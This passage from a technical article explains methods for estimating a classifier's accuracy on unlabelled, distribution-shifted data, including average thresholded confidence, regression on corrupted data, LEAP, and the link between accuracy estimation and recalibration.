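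A regression can improve on this. As Moreo explains, the developer creates several altered versions of the labelled data and estimates how much accuracy falls when confidence falls. For the single network, using corruption levels 1 and 3, accuracy falls by an estimated 3.2 points for each point of confidence lost. At level 5, confidence has fallen by 6.4 points, so the estimated accuracy is about 72%, only 3 points too high. This worked because levels 1, 3 and 5 use the same kinds of corruption. On the wildlife photographs, the ratio for a single network was about 1.5, so a developer who used 3.2 there would have predicted far too large a fall in accuracy.

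*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy on new data as the share of predictions with confidence above a threshold, instead of averaging the confidences. The developer chooses the threshold on labelled data so that the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy on those data.

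Suppose accuracy on 1,000 labelled cases is 90%, and the threshold is set so that 900 predictions lie above it. If 40 of these are wrong, 40 of the 100 predictions below the threshold must be right. On 1,000 new cases, 700 predictions lie above the same threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. This is correct if the number of wrong predictions above the threshold still equals the number of right predictions below it. If 100 predictions above it are wrong and only 50 below it are right, true accuracy is 65%.

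ATC depends only on the order of the confidences. Any strictly increasing correction moves the threshold and the confidences together, so the estimate does not change. ATC can therefore work even when the classifier is badly calibrated, but this kind of recalibration cannot fix its estimate when the balance changes.

Researchers still used both methods as baselines in 2025 and 2026. Moreo selected them and LEAP for their especially good results. LEAP assumes label shift and solves a system of equations to estimate how often the classifier confuses each pair of classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how widely the predictions spread across the classes, so that a classifier that confidently gives nearly every input the same label does not look accurate.

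*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes average confidence as one of the most widely used methods, but warns that it can overstate performance and that ATC can also remain biased. It states that both methods require covariate shift, but the sharp and blurred scans show that covariate shift alone is not enough. Average confidence also requires a gap of zero on the new data, and ATC requires its errors to balance there.

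Moreo proves that, with two classes, estimating accuracy on unlabelled data is as hard as recalibrating on it. A developer with a perfect accuracy estimator could apply it to all inputs that received the same score. The share of positives among those inputs equals their accuracy if the classifier labels them positive, and one minus their accuracy if it labels them negative. That share is the calibrated probability for the score. Conversely, averaging perfectly calibrated probabilities for the positive and the negative predictions gives the accuracy.

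No method can do either without assuming something about the shift. Two hospitals could have identical scans, and therefore identical classifier outputs, but if their doctors define the disease differently, the classifier could be 90% accurate in one and 60% in the other. A small labelled sample avoids the problem. If accuracy is near 70%, an estimate from 200 randomly chosen new cases has a standard error of about 3 points, far less than the 17-point error of simple DoC for the single network.
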